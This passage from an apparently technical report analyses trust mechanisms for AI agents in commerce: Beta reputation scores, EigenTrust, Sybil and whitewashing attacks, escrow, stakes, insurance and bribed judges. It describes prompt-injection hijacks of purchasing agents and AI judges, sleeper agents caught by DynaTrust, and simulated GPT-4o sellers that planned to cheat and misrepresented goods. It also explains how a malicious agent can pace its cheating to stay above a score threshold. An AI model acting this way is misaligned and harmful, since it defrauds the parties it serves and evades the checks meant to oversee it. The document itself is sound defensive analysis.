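The manufacturer could instead let one agent read the supplier's messages freely and negotiate, but give it no power to pay or sign. When the talks end, the agent fills in a draft order with the part number, quantity, price and delivery date, and the harness checks each field against the manufacturer's limits. A person reads any terms that do not fit the fields. The supplier may still talk the agent into a poor deal within those limits. If the price limit is $8,500 and the supplier would have accepted $8,000, the manufacturer could overpay by up to $500. The harness should not show the agent the price limit, because a supplier that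 can manipulate the agent could also get the agent to reveal it.

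## Reputation scores when an agent's conduct can change

Keeping the supplier's messages away from the buyer's planning model stops the supplier's agent from taking over the model, but it doesn't help the buyer predict whether the parts will arrive. Buyers usually judge that from how the supplier has treated earlier customers. A reputation score summarizes this record as a number, which the buyer can use to estimate P, the chance of honest performance.

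The record describes whoever controlled the agent at the time, and a hijacked agent keeps it.

### Counting good and bad dealings

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from r good dealings and s bad ones. Let θ be the unknown chance that the next dealing goes well. Before there is any record, every value of θ between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. For a given θ, the chance of seeing this record is proportional to θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ, so by Bayes' rule that expression gives the shape of the updated belief. Statisticians call this shape a beta distribution, and its average is

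score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A supplier with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven good dealings and one bad one scores 0.8. A supplier with one good dealing and one bad one also scores 0.5, as does one with a hundred of each, so the buyer should look at the counts as well as the score.

The $8,000 order required a 94.1% chance of honest performance. A supplier with a perfect record reaches that after 15 dealings, since 16/17 is 94.1%. If those dealings are $50 orders, the supplier qualifies after delivering only $750 worth of parts. Jøsang and Ismail therefore let larger transactions count for more. If an $8,000 order counts as one dealing and smaller orders count in proportion, fifteen $50 orders raise the score only from 0.5 to 0.52.

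Jøsang and Ismail also recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other and making some honest sales. The men nearly profited from their reputations, but the buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

The formula gives an interaction from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) explain that the underlying model assumes each party has a fixed probability of good conduct. That assumption fails when an agent is hijacked.

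### Forgetting and penalties

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old record each time a new dealing comes in. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, combine it with a penalty ω that makes each failure count more than a success. The system keeps two running totals, a for good conduct and b for bad:

- after a good dealing, a becomes γa + 1 and b becomes γb
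- after a bad dealing, a becomes γa and b becomes γb + ω
- the score is a/(a + b).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a dealing keeps about 60% of its weight after ten more dealings, and the total weight of a perfect record never exceeds that of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 fresh dealings.

Suppose an agent performs well with probability ρ. On average, each dealing adds ρ to a, which settles where a = γa + ρ, or a = ρ/(1 − γ). In the same way, b settles at ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels, and the score settles around

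ρ/(ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

An agent that is reliable 90% of the time, with ω = 3, therefore scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Forgetting changes how fast the score moves but not the value it settles at. Because of the penalty, the score is no longer a probability. A buyer who compared it directly with the 94.1% threshold would be too strict, because a supplier that is reliable 94.1% of the time scores only about 0.84.

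Now suppose an outsider hijacks a supplier's agent that has a long, perfect record, and it starts failing every check. With γ = 0.95, it begins with a = 20 and b close to 0. After n failures, a is 20 × 0.95ⁿ and b is 20ω(1 − 0.95ⁿ), so the score falls below 0.5 once

0.95ⁿ < ω/(1 + ω).

With ω = 3 the right-hand side is 0.75, and 0.95ⁿ first drops below that at n = 6. The table compares other settings, and its rows without forgetting start from 200 successes.

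| Forgetting γ | Penalty ω | Score before the hijack | Score after one failure | Failure that takes it below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 201st |
| none | 3 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 67th |
| 0.985 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.956 | 20th |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 14th |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.864 | 6th |

Faster reactions have two drawbacks. With γ = 0.95 and ω = 3, the score of an ordinary supplier that is 90% reliable drops below 0.5 after four failures in a row, compared with twelve if ω = 1. The hijacked supplier also needs 40 good dealings after its six failures to bring its score back to 0.9, even if its owner fixed the agent the same day.

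No setting prevents a large theft on the first bad transaction. The score is highest just before the first failure, so the hijacked agent would qualify for the $8,000 order in every row. The score falls only after the money is gone, and a heavier penalty would not recover it. A covertly malicious agent that knows the formula can also space out its cheating to stay above the cut-off. With ω = 3 and a cut-off of 0.5, it can cheat on almost one order in four.

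### Pooling other agents' ratings

A buyer that has never dealt with the supplier has to rely on other agents' ratings. The simplest method adds up everyone's r and s. Jøsang and Ismail also discount each report according to the rater's own reputation. In their formula, ten good reports from one rater count as about four and a half if that rater has ten good dealings and no bad ones, and as zero if it has no record. The discount assumes that an agent that trades honestly also rates honestly, which may not be true.

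EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina devised in 2003 for file-sharing networks, applies such discounts to a whole network at once:

1. Each agent i subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its ratings of all other agents add up to 1. Call its rating of j cᵢⱼ. An agent cannot gain influence by exaggerating how satisfied it is with everyone.
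3. The system gives each agent a score tⱼ equal to the ratings it receives, weighted by the raters' own scores. It reserves a share d of all trust for a few agents that its designers trust in advance, and pⱼ is agent j's portion of that share:

tⱼ = (1 − d) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + d × pⱼ.

4. It recalculates the scores until they stop changing.

Suppose d is 0.2 and the manufacturer is the only agent trusted in advance. The manufacturer gives 90% of its rating to an honest supplier and 10% to a fraudster that has filled a few small orders. If both rate only the manufacturer, the honest supplier scores 0.40 and the fraudster 0.04. These scores are shares of the network's trust, not probabilities. If the fraudster then creates a second identity and the two rate only each other, the fraudster's score rises to 0.10 and the honest supplier's falls to 0.34, although the manufacturer's ratings have not changed.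 Adding a thousand more identities would not raise the fraudster's own score further, because all the trust its group receives still comes from the manufacturer's 10%.

### False identities and limits on trust

In a Sybil attack, an agent creates extra identities to inflate a reputation score. Separate agents can do the same by colluding, and either method can also lower an honest rival's score through false complaints.

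In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied which scoring rules can withstand Sybil attacks. They modelled ratings as links in a fixed network. The attacker can create any number of identities and link them however it likes, but cannot change other agents' ratings. They proved that no rule can be Sybil-proof if it considers only the pattern of ratings and treats all agents alike. The attacker can build a fake copy of the entire network, and such a rule has to give each fake agent the same score as its original, so one of the attacker's identities ties with the best-rated agent.

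A rule can resist false identities if it starts from an agent the buyer already trusts, usually the buyer itself, and follows ratings outward. One such rule treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and scores the supplier by how much could flow to it from the buyer. False identities behind the fraudster do not widen the pipes leading to it. Cheng and Friedman set conditions under which rules of this kind are guaranteed to resist false identities, including that extending a path must never increase its value. EigenTrust also starts from trusted agents, but in the example above the fraudster gained by sending trust around in a circle. The guarantee covers only false identities, so it does not help if honest agents have rated the fraudster highly by mistake, or if an outsider hijacks an agent they were right to trust.

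*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea of limited pipes to payments. Each agent has a limit on how much it will risk on another, and a payment can go ahead only if enough unused capacity connects the buyer to the seller. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, reserves that capacity during the transaction. Good or neutral feedback from the buyer releases it, and a complaint uses it up permanently. If two honest agents each extend $10 to a fraudster's group, honest buyers can lose at most $20 to that group, however many identities it creates. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within this bound. Authorising a common payment cost about $0.04–$0.21.

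Unlike a score, this limit holds even when an agent's first bad dealing is a theft. But if honest agents have extended $8,000 in credit to a supplier and an outsider hijacks its agent, all $8,000 is at risk. The system also needs some honest agents to start from. A malicious buyer can use up honest sellers' capacity with false complaints, but Zhang and colleagues require it to pay honest sellers before it can do so. If a payment can pass through at most four links, the attacker can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it has paid.

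### Returning under a new name

An agent with a bad score can also discard its identity and register again, which researchers call whitewashing. Under the Beta formula a newcomer scores 0.5, so a cheating agent whose score falls below 0.5 can raise it by registering again. Jøsang and Ismail assume that no agent can change its identity, but an agent identified by a cryptographic key can easily generate a new one.

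Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. Players eventually leave, occasionally misbehave by mistake, and can take a new name for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have returned under new names.

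Starting over therefore has to cost more than cheating earns. If a new supplier has to accept $20 less than its normal profit on each of its first 15 orders, starting over costs it $300, which will not deter it from taking $8,000. An entry fee works in the same way but excludes honest agents that expect to trade little. Friedman and Resnick also considered free names that an agent cannot replace. A registry could issue one to each registered business, but it would have to establish who was behind each application. None of these measures deters a hijacker, because it uses someone else's name.

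Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for plans to cheat in a simulated market where GPT-4o ran all the buyers and sellers. When ratings were the only safeguard, every seller's answers to the researchers' questions showed an intention to cheat near the end, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. The questions may have planted some of these ideas, so the sellers' conduct is better evidence. They misrepresented the goods in about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%.

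### Ratings of real agents in 2026

Agent ratings in deployed systems are already easy to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined every rating made up to 13 May 2026 on three blockchains that use ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents. On each blockchain, over 98% of the ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, one of the three, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents there commonly use.

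| Blockchain | Reviewers in suspected groups | Rated agents with no other ratings | Typical cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

The researchers treated reviewers as a suspected group if their accounts had first received money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a Sybil attack, since a currency exchange can be the first to fund many strangers' accounts. Among agents that also had other ratings, ratings from suspected groups raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

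The cost of manipulation doesn't depend on that method. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, and v is the highest possible rating, the number of top ratings it needs to reach a target average τ is

k = n(τ − m)/(v − τ), rounded up.

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 70 out of 100 needs 40 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 11 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one. The standard also allows ratings above 100 and below zero. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

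These findings concern the raw ratings. ERC-8004 leaves filtering to others, but the filters its designers expected do not yet exist. Payments are also small, with a median of $0.70 per agent on Base. Requiring proof of payment for each rating would make manipulation more expensive, though a fraudster can pay its own second identity and lose only the transaction fees.

### Why some doubt should remain

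Even a genuine record can become so good that a supplier loses almost nothing by being careless. Suppose a competent supplier that takes care delivers good parts 95% of the time, and an incompetent one 50% of the time. A customer who is 99.9% sure that its supplier is competent then receives a bad delivery. This is ten times as likely from an incompetent supplier, so the odds that the supplier is competent fall from 999:1 to about 100:1, and the customer is still 99% sure.

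George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001) that a lasting possibility of change can restore a supplier's incentive to take care. In their model, a new owner, who may be incompetent, can replace the current one at any time without customers noticing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a new owner before each order, and half of new owners are incompetent. Customers can then never be more than 95% sure that the supplier is competent, and one bad delivery lowers that to about 66%. A competent supplier therefore has a reason to take care with every order, provided that care takes little enough effort and future business matters to it.

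Christopher Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006) applies similar reasoning to governments that switch between trustworthy and opportunistic without the public seeing the change. A betrayal reveals that the government is opportunistic, which would end public trust for good if governments could never change. Because they can, trust returns gradually. An opportunistic government may also behave well to build up trust before betraying it.

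A forgetting factor is a crude way to maintain such doubt. In the hijack table, one failure after 200 successes lowers the score by half a percentage point without forgetting, but by almost 14 points with γ = 0.95 and ω = 3. Models may not stay cautious on their own, since the more capable ones in *Trust Between AI Agents* checked a proven partner far less.

The economic argument also assumes that whoever controls the supplier's agent understands the consequences of a bad score and cares about them. An outsider who has hijacked the agent doesn't care, and a language model may not connect its conduct with those consequences. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four models write product listings in a simulated market where complaints lowered a seller's rating and sales. The lost sales alone barely changed how often the models invented product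 features. The rate fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, when the software reminded a seller after each drop in its rating to reconsider what might have caused it, and kept the resulting lesson in memory. The buyer can't tell whether a supplier has installed such a reminder.

Complaints can also be mistaken, and under the Beta score these cost honest sellers 4% of their sales. Yang and colleagues propose a penalty of

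c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of customers who complain, τ is a little above the share who would complain about an honest seller, r is here the seller's current rating, and c and λ set the severity. Honest sellers lost no sales under this rule. It punishes highly rated sellers more because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine their claims less closely, but they chose the size of that effect themselves and did not measure it.

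### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses Beta scores to find sleeper agents in teams that work for one principal. Sleeper agents behave well until a trigger sets them off. A small model screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction looks doubtful, the system asks a jury of other agents to vote, and weights each vote by the juror's trust score times its stated confidence. One juror with a trust score of 0.9 and confidence of 0.9 outvotes two jurors who each have a trust score of 0.5 and confidence of 0.6. The verdict updates the sender's score, and an unsafe instruction counts far more than a safe one. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a fresh copy without its memory.

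The researchers tested this on programming tasks with five models and four frameworks, mixing one attack with every five ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolating an agent after any failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence, blocked 48.7% of attacks. DynaTrust was nearly as secure as instant isolation, without the loss of useful work, but most of its protection came from examining each message. A version without trust history blocked about 80% of attacks on average across the 20 combinations of model and framework. Adding the history raised this to 92% and cut false alarms from 6.6% to 2.4%.

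The history also took effect slowly. In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's score dropped visibly at turn 7, but the system did not isolate the agent until turn 69. The jury could block individual instructions in the meantime, but any it missed came from an agent the system still trusted.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of the jurors have to be honest. The attacks in their paper were harmful instructions that a juror could recognise by reading them. Reading would not expose a false statement that the parts have shipped, because it looks the same as a true one. Starting a fresh copy of the agent removes a hijack stored in its memory, but the copy will still have any harmful aim that comes from the model itself.

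### Tying permissions to several scores

A single score can hide a problem if the agent stays pleasant and cooperative while something else goes wrong. Nipu and colleagues therefore keep five scores, for the accuracy of an agent's claims, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Each follows the update with γ and ω above. A low score for accuracy also drags down the ones that depend on it. If behaviour depends on accuracy with strength C, its adjusted score is

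behaviour × (1 − C × (1 − accuracy)).

An agent with a behaviour score of 0.97 and an accuracy score of 0.125 has an adjusted behaviour score of 0.29 if C is 0.8.

The system then combines the five adjusted scores into an average that stays close to the lowest. With equal weights and the study's settings, this average can't exceed 1.31 times the lowest score, so this agent's combined score is at most 0.16, however agreeable it is. The system recalculates the score at every step and withdraws any permission whose threshold the agent no longer meets. Nipu and colleagues present this as proof that their method resolves the trust-vulnerability paradox of Xu and colleagues.

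The proof assumes that each of the five areas has a check that gives informative, if imperfect, results. It shows that an agent loses its permissions once a check detects the hidden failure, but not that any check will detect it. For example, a supplier that plans to keep the $8,000 can describe its parts accurately, stick to its role and follow every rule until the money arrives.

The evidence is a numerical simulation that uses random numbers as the check results and involves no language model. After 80 steps, the simulated agent's chance of passing the accuracy check falls from about 90% to 30%, while its behaviour stays good. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 further steps on average. Honest agents' individual scores settle around 0.75, and by the study's formula, three steps lower the accuracy score only to about 0.7. The combined score must therefore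 have been close to its threshold of 0.55 before the attack, which probably explains part of the speed. Honest agents might then often lose the permission by bad luck, but Nipu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The manufacturer can apply the same principle to money by letting the score set the size of the prepayment. Coleman's inequality, solved for the loss, allows at most

L = G × P/(1 − P).

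A manufacturer that stands to gain $500 from a deal could advance up to $4,500 to a supplier with a 90% chance of performing honestly. If an outsider hijacks the supplier's agent tomorrow, the manufacturer can lose the $4,500 before the supplier's reputation score changes.

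## Escrow, stakes and fair exchange

Whichever side goes first risks getting nothing in return, whether the manufacturer prepays or the supplier ships before it is paid. Traders have long dealt with this by giving the money to somebody both sides trust, or by asking the less trusted side for a deposit.

### Why two strangers cannot do it alone

Suppose the supplier is selling a technical drawing as a file. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, lists three requirements for a fair procedure. First, if both sides follow the rules and want the deal, each receives the other's item. Second, the procedure always comes to a definite end for an honest side. Third, an honest side never loses anything valuable because the other side cheated.

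In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that no procedure with fixed rules can guarantee all of this if the two sides distrust each other and have no third party. In any such procedure, the agents exchange messages in rounds, and in some round the manufacturer first has enough of the file to use it. The supplier won't send the message that completes this usable part unless it already has the payment, which must have arrived in an earlier round. But the supplier could have stopped after that earlier round and kept both the money and the file, so the procedure is not fair.

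The proof assumes that an item is useless until it is complete and that nobody can take it back. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for networks in which every message arrives on time, so slow messages are not the cause. They found that both sides still need some identified party that they trust beforehand. Dalton, Thomas and Cheung (2023), in *Two Party Fair Exchange*, dispute that strong fairness needs a third party, but their paper is a preprint and its claim needs independent checking.

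The result rules out a guarantee of fair exchange, but the parties can still make a sensible deal. The manufacturer could order the parts in ten batches and pay $800 for each batch when the previous one arrives, so that neither side ever risks much more than $800. One side still has to go first with each batch, and whichever side is ahead at the end can leave without providing what it still owes.

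### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the money until the supplier has delivered. For the $8,000 order it works like this:

1. Both companies sign a description of the parts, a deadline, a method of inspection and the name of the escrow agent.
2. The manufacturer pays $8,000 to the escrow agent, which confirms this to the supplier.
3. The supplier ships the parts.
4. Somebody checks the parts against the description.
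5. The escrow agent pays the supplier if they match. If they don't, or if the deadline passes, it refunds the manufacturer.

Suppose the service costs $80, and a failed order costs the manufacturer another $300 in delay. The manufacturer then gains $420 instead of $500 if the order succeeds, and loses $380 instead of $8,000 if it fails. The chance of honest performance it needs to break even falls from 94.1% to 380/800, or 47.5%.

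Escrow protects against a covertly malicious supplier because the supplier isn't paid if it sends nothing. It also protects against a hijacked agent if that agent cannot trigger or redirect the payment. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent reports deliveries, planted text can make it report parts that never arrived, so the warehouse should report deliveries instead. The escrow agent should pay only the account that the supplier's finance department signed for at the start. The manufacturer also has to choose the escrow agent from its own list, since a fraudster can recommend one it runs.

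If an item is digital, the escrow agent can hold both sides' items, check them and release them together. The protected program in an NDAI negotiation does this with a secret and its price. Pagnia and colleagues point out that the check can become a way to cheat. If the manufacturer provides the program that tests the drawing, the program could send the manufacturer a copy and report a failure. The escrow agent can prevent this by running the program where it cannot communicate. The drawing's supplier can also cheat if it knows the test. For example, if a test only looks for certain keywords, any text containing them will pass.

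### Calling the third party only in a dispute

An escrow agent that handles every sale is expensive when agents make thousands of small ones. In the 1990s Asokan and colleagues developed optimistic fair exchange, in which the third party acts only if something goes wrong. Pagnia and colleagues describe a version that suits the sale of a file:

1. The supplier encrypts the drawing with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it. It signs both together with the description and the price, and sends everything to the manufacturer.
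2. The manufacturer checks the signature and pays.
3. The supplier sends the key. The third party never hears of the sale.
4. If no key arrives, the manufacturer takes the signed package and proof of payment to the third party, which decrypts the key and hands it over.

If the supplier encrypted rubbish, the third party cannot produce the drawing, but the signature proves who cheated. The manufacturer then has to get a refund or go to court.

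Card payments are similar because the card company can reverse them. Pagnia and colleagues advise that whoever holds a reversible item should send it first. The manufacturer can therefore pay by card before delivery, as long as the parts are due before its right to reverse the payment expires. It should not pay before delivery by a method that nobody can reverse.

In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved that in any fair and timely contract-signing procedure, a side that waits before calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. For example, a supplier that can still either complete or cancel the sale might use the delay to look for a buyer who pays more.

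### Paying for a key

A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money by fixed rules, can take the third party's place in the sale of a file. The supplier encrypts the drawing with a key k and sends the manufacturer the encrypted file together with the hash h = H(k). The manufacturer locks $8,000 in the contract, which pays the supplier if it publishes a value whose hash is h before the deadline. The supplier can collect only by publishing k, which the manufacturer then uses to decrypt the file. If the supplier doesn't publish k in time, the contract refunds the manufacturer.

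This hash-locked exchange does not contradict Even and Yacobi, because both sides trust the blockchain to run the contract correctly. The hash proves that the supplier published the right key, but not that the file contains the drawing, so the supplier must also provide a mathematical proof of the contents or have somebody vouch for them.

Releasing a cryptographic key cannot deliver a crate of machine parts. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) notes that automatic enforcement works only while the assets remain under the contract's technical control. A smart contract can hold the $8,000 but cannot check what is in the manufacturer's warehouse, so it has to rely on an outside witness, such as the carrier or an inspector. The carrier can sign a statement that a 40-kilogram crate arrived on Tuesday, but usually cannot confirm that the parts inside are the right size.

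### How large a stake has to be

If the supplier must have cash in advance, for example to buy steel, the manufacturer can ask it to deposit a stake that it forfeits if it cheats. Let G be what the supplier gains by keeping the money and sending nothing, q the chance that somebody detects and proves this, and S the stake. If detection also forces the supplier to repay the money, cheating earns G with probability 1 − q and costs S with probability q. It does not pay if

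(1 − q) × G ≤ q × S, so S ≥ G(1 − q)/q.

With G = $8,000 and q = 0.8, the stake must be at least $2,000. If the supplier keeps the money even when caught, it gains G for certain, so the condition is

G ≤ q × S, so S ≥ G/q,

which gives $10,000. The calculation leaves out the supplier's profit from honest trade, which would lower both figures.

| Chance of detection | Stake if the supplier has to repay | Stake if it keeps the money |
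|---|---|---|
| 95% | $421 | $8,421 |
| 80% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 20% | $32,000 | $40,000 |

The stake must also cover every order open at the same time. A supplier with $10,000 staked and ten open orders of $8,000 each could take $80,000 at once.

Detection rates are hard to know beforehand. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for markets run by agents, bases its minimum stakes on these rates and uses 33% as the pessimistic figure for one level of checking. At that rate, the larger stake rises to more than $24,000.

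False accusations raise it too. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a staking scheme for groups of learning agents, shows that the stake's deterrent effect depends on how much more often the system flags a cheat than an honest agent. If an honest supplier has a chance f of losing its stake by mistake, the second condition becomes

S ≥ G/(q − f).

With f = 5%, the stake rises to $10,667 and an honest supplier loses $533 per order on average, which may be more than its profit. If the system flags honest suppliers as often as cheats, no stake deters cheating.

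Large stakes are costly even without mistakes. At 10% interest a year, locking up $10,000 for a month costs a supplier about $82. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that can abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new name. A stake makes this less tempting, but it also makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. Stakes also favour wealthy agents, as Hu and Rong point out, so a small but reliable supplier may be unable to compete.

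### When the supplier's agent is hijacked

The calculation assumes that whoever gains from the fraud also owns the stake. If an outsider hijacks the supplier's agent and diverts the $8,000, the honest supplier loses the stake, just as it would bear other penalties. The outsider's expected gain is still $8,000, or $1,600 if there is an 80% chance of recovering the money, however large the stake is.

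The stake is still useful as compensation if it goes to the victim. BE-CTDE shares part of each forfeited stake among the agents it did not flag. If ten agents stake $10,000 each and the system shares out half of one forfeited stake, the other nine each receive about $556, which gives them a reason to welcome accusations against one another.

The stake also gives the supplier a reason to secure its agent. Suppose better security cuts the chance of a hijack from 2% to 0.5% per order. With a $10,000 stake and an 80% detection rate, this saves the supplier an average of 0.015 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $120 per order, so the security is worth buying if it costs less than that per order.

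### Insurance and who should bear the loss

Insurance can cover what escrow and stakes leave over. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose rules for this called the Agentic Risk Standard. They use escrow for an agent's fee, since the customer can judge the work before paying. Insurance is for jobs in which the agent has to handle the customer's money first. In their example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. Its $2 fee goes into escrow, the customer pays a premium of 20 cents, and the agent puts up $1 as collateral. If M is the money at risk, D the collateral, p the insurer's estimate of the chance of failure and λ its margin for costs and profit, the premium is

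p × (M − D) × (1 + λ).

For an $8,000 prepayment with $2,000 of collateral, a 2% chance of failure and a 30% margin, the premium is $156, and the manufacturer keeps $344 of the $500 it hoped to save. With a 10% chance of failure the premium is $780, which is more than the saving, so the manufacturer should go elsewhere. Insurance protects the manufacturer from a ruinous loss, but it doesn't make a deal worthwhile when the expected loss is greater than the saving.

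Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the insurer charged no margin, customers insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the insurer ended $1,412 in debt. With a margin of 100%, customers insured only 13% of jobs and losses fell by 24%. An insurer that charged no margin and failed to recognise any risky job ended more than $67,000 in debt. The fall in losses leaves out premiums, so it overstates how much better off customers were. Hua and colleagues also chose how customers and sellers behaved, without trying to match real markets. Three of the seven authors work for t54.ai or Virtuals, companies with products in this area.

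The simulation treats failures as independent, which may be its most optimistic assumption. An insurer with 10,000 such policies and a 2% failure rate expects 200 claims, and if failures are independent it will almost never see more than 250. But if 2,000 of the insured agents run on the same model and a new form of prompt injection hijacks half of them, the insurer faces 1,000 claims in a few days.

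As a starting point, each loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. If planted text hijacks the supplier's sales agent, that is usually the supplier, because it chose the agent's software and permissions. If the manufacturer's harness then pays an account missing from its own register, the manufacturer skipped a simple check and should bear part of the loss. When the harmful aim comes from the model itself, the case for making its developer bear the loss is stronger, because neither company could have found the fault. An insurer should leave each side with some of the loss so that both have more reason to be careful.

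*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need smart contracts because nobody can sue an agent. A court can still hold the company behind the agent responsible if the victim can identify that company. Hua and colleagues leave open which failures software should settle and which should go to people or the courts.

### When the judge is wrong or bribed

All these arrangements depend on somebody deciding whether the supplier did the work properly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a procedure for work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The supplier deposits a stake before it starts, and the work is accepted as good unless the customer objects within a set time and deposits an equal bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents does.

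The bond discourages frivolous complaints. A manufacturer that would recover $8,000 by winning and lose a $2,000 bond by losing should object only if its chance of winning is above 20%. But if a dispute costs $500 in staff time and fees, a malicious supplier can leave $400 worth of parts out of every order and expect no complaint. A fixed scale of deductions, such as a price per missing part, avoids some of these disputes.

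Paying auditors to agree with each other creates another weakness. In *TRUST* (2026), auditors vote on an AI system's work. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who vote against it may lose money, especially if they have poor records. If a dishonest supplier pays three of five auditors $500 each to approve an $8,000 fraud, those three form the majority and collect the normal reward as well as the bribe, while the two honest auditors risk a penalty. Choosing auditors at random and keeping their names secret until they have voted makes bribery harder, and allowing appeals to a larger panel makes it more expensive.

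An AI judge is also open to prompt injection, because it has to read the work it judges. A supplier can hide an instruction in the delivery report telling the judge to approve the work. Reid and colleagues recommend that contracts for large orders name the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period. The money has to stay in escrow until that period ends.

### Agent escrow in 2026

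Payment systems for agents arrived before escrow did. According to Gatta and colleagues, x402, which lets software pay for web services in digital dollars, launched in May 2025. It transfers payments but does not hold them until delivery. Hua and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that in most deployments the customer still pays in advance and bears the risk.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft published on 25 February, is the main attempt to standardise escrow for agents. A customer locks payment in a smart contract, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator named for the job approves or rejects it. Once the work is in, only the evaluator can mark the job as complete.

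That gives the evaluator great power. A participant in *ERC-8183*, the draft's public discussion, reported an attack in which one person uses two addresses to act as both supplier and evaluator. The evaluator approves and the contract pays, but the customer receives nothing and the record looks normal. The manufacturer can avoid this by choosing the evaluator itself, but then the supplier has to worry that the manufacturer and the evaluator are the same party.

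The reported tests are small. In an April post in *ERC-8183* (2026), the operator of an automated evaluator says that it staked 100 tokens on a test network and rejected its first job, scoring the work 58. The tokens were free test money, so the trial shows that the steps run but not that the stake deters anyone. Another developer reports in *ERC-8183* that an evaluator combining Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek rejected a job because one of the three found too little evidence. Requiring all three to agree makes it harder to get bad work accepted. But if each model wrongly rejects 5% of good work, independently of the others, the evaluator rejects about 14% of it (1 − 0.95³). In a reply in *ERC-8183*, a participant welcomes the first deployment with real users that they knew of.

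Staked checking was further behind. The ERC-8004 standard includes a registry for independent checks, including some in which checkers would put up a stake and repeat an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry by 13 May 2026. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) proposes replacing the evaluator with software that checks a mathematical proof. In its example, a travel agency's agent collects its fee from escrow by proving that it has booked a family's trip and obtained the visa. The family gets a refund if the visa is refused or the deadline passes. This removes a judge who could be bribed, but the proof still depends on accurate reports from the booking system and the visa office.

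## Cooperation in repeated dealings and binding commitments

Escrow and stakes protect a single order. If the manufacturer buys parts every month, the supplier has another reason to perform, because it would lose later orders by cheating on one. That reason is stronger when the later orders are worth more and when an outsider is less likely to take over one of the agents before those orders are placed.

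### The value of future orders

Economists study this situation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both sides choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (ship good parts, pay in full) or defect. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) used these payoffs, shown here for the agent on the left:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
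| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, an agent scores higher by defecting, whatever its partner does. Two self-interested agents therefore both defect and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by both cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one point in the next round. It accounts for both interest and the chance that there is no next round. If orders are monthly, interest hardly matters, so δ is roughly the chance that the two sides deal again, and they can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in all.

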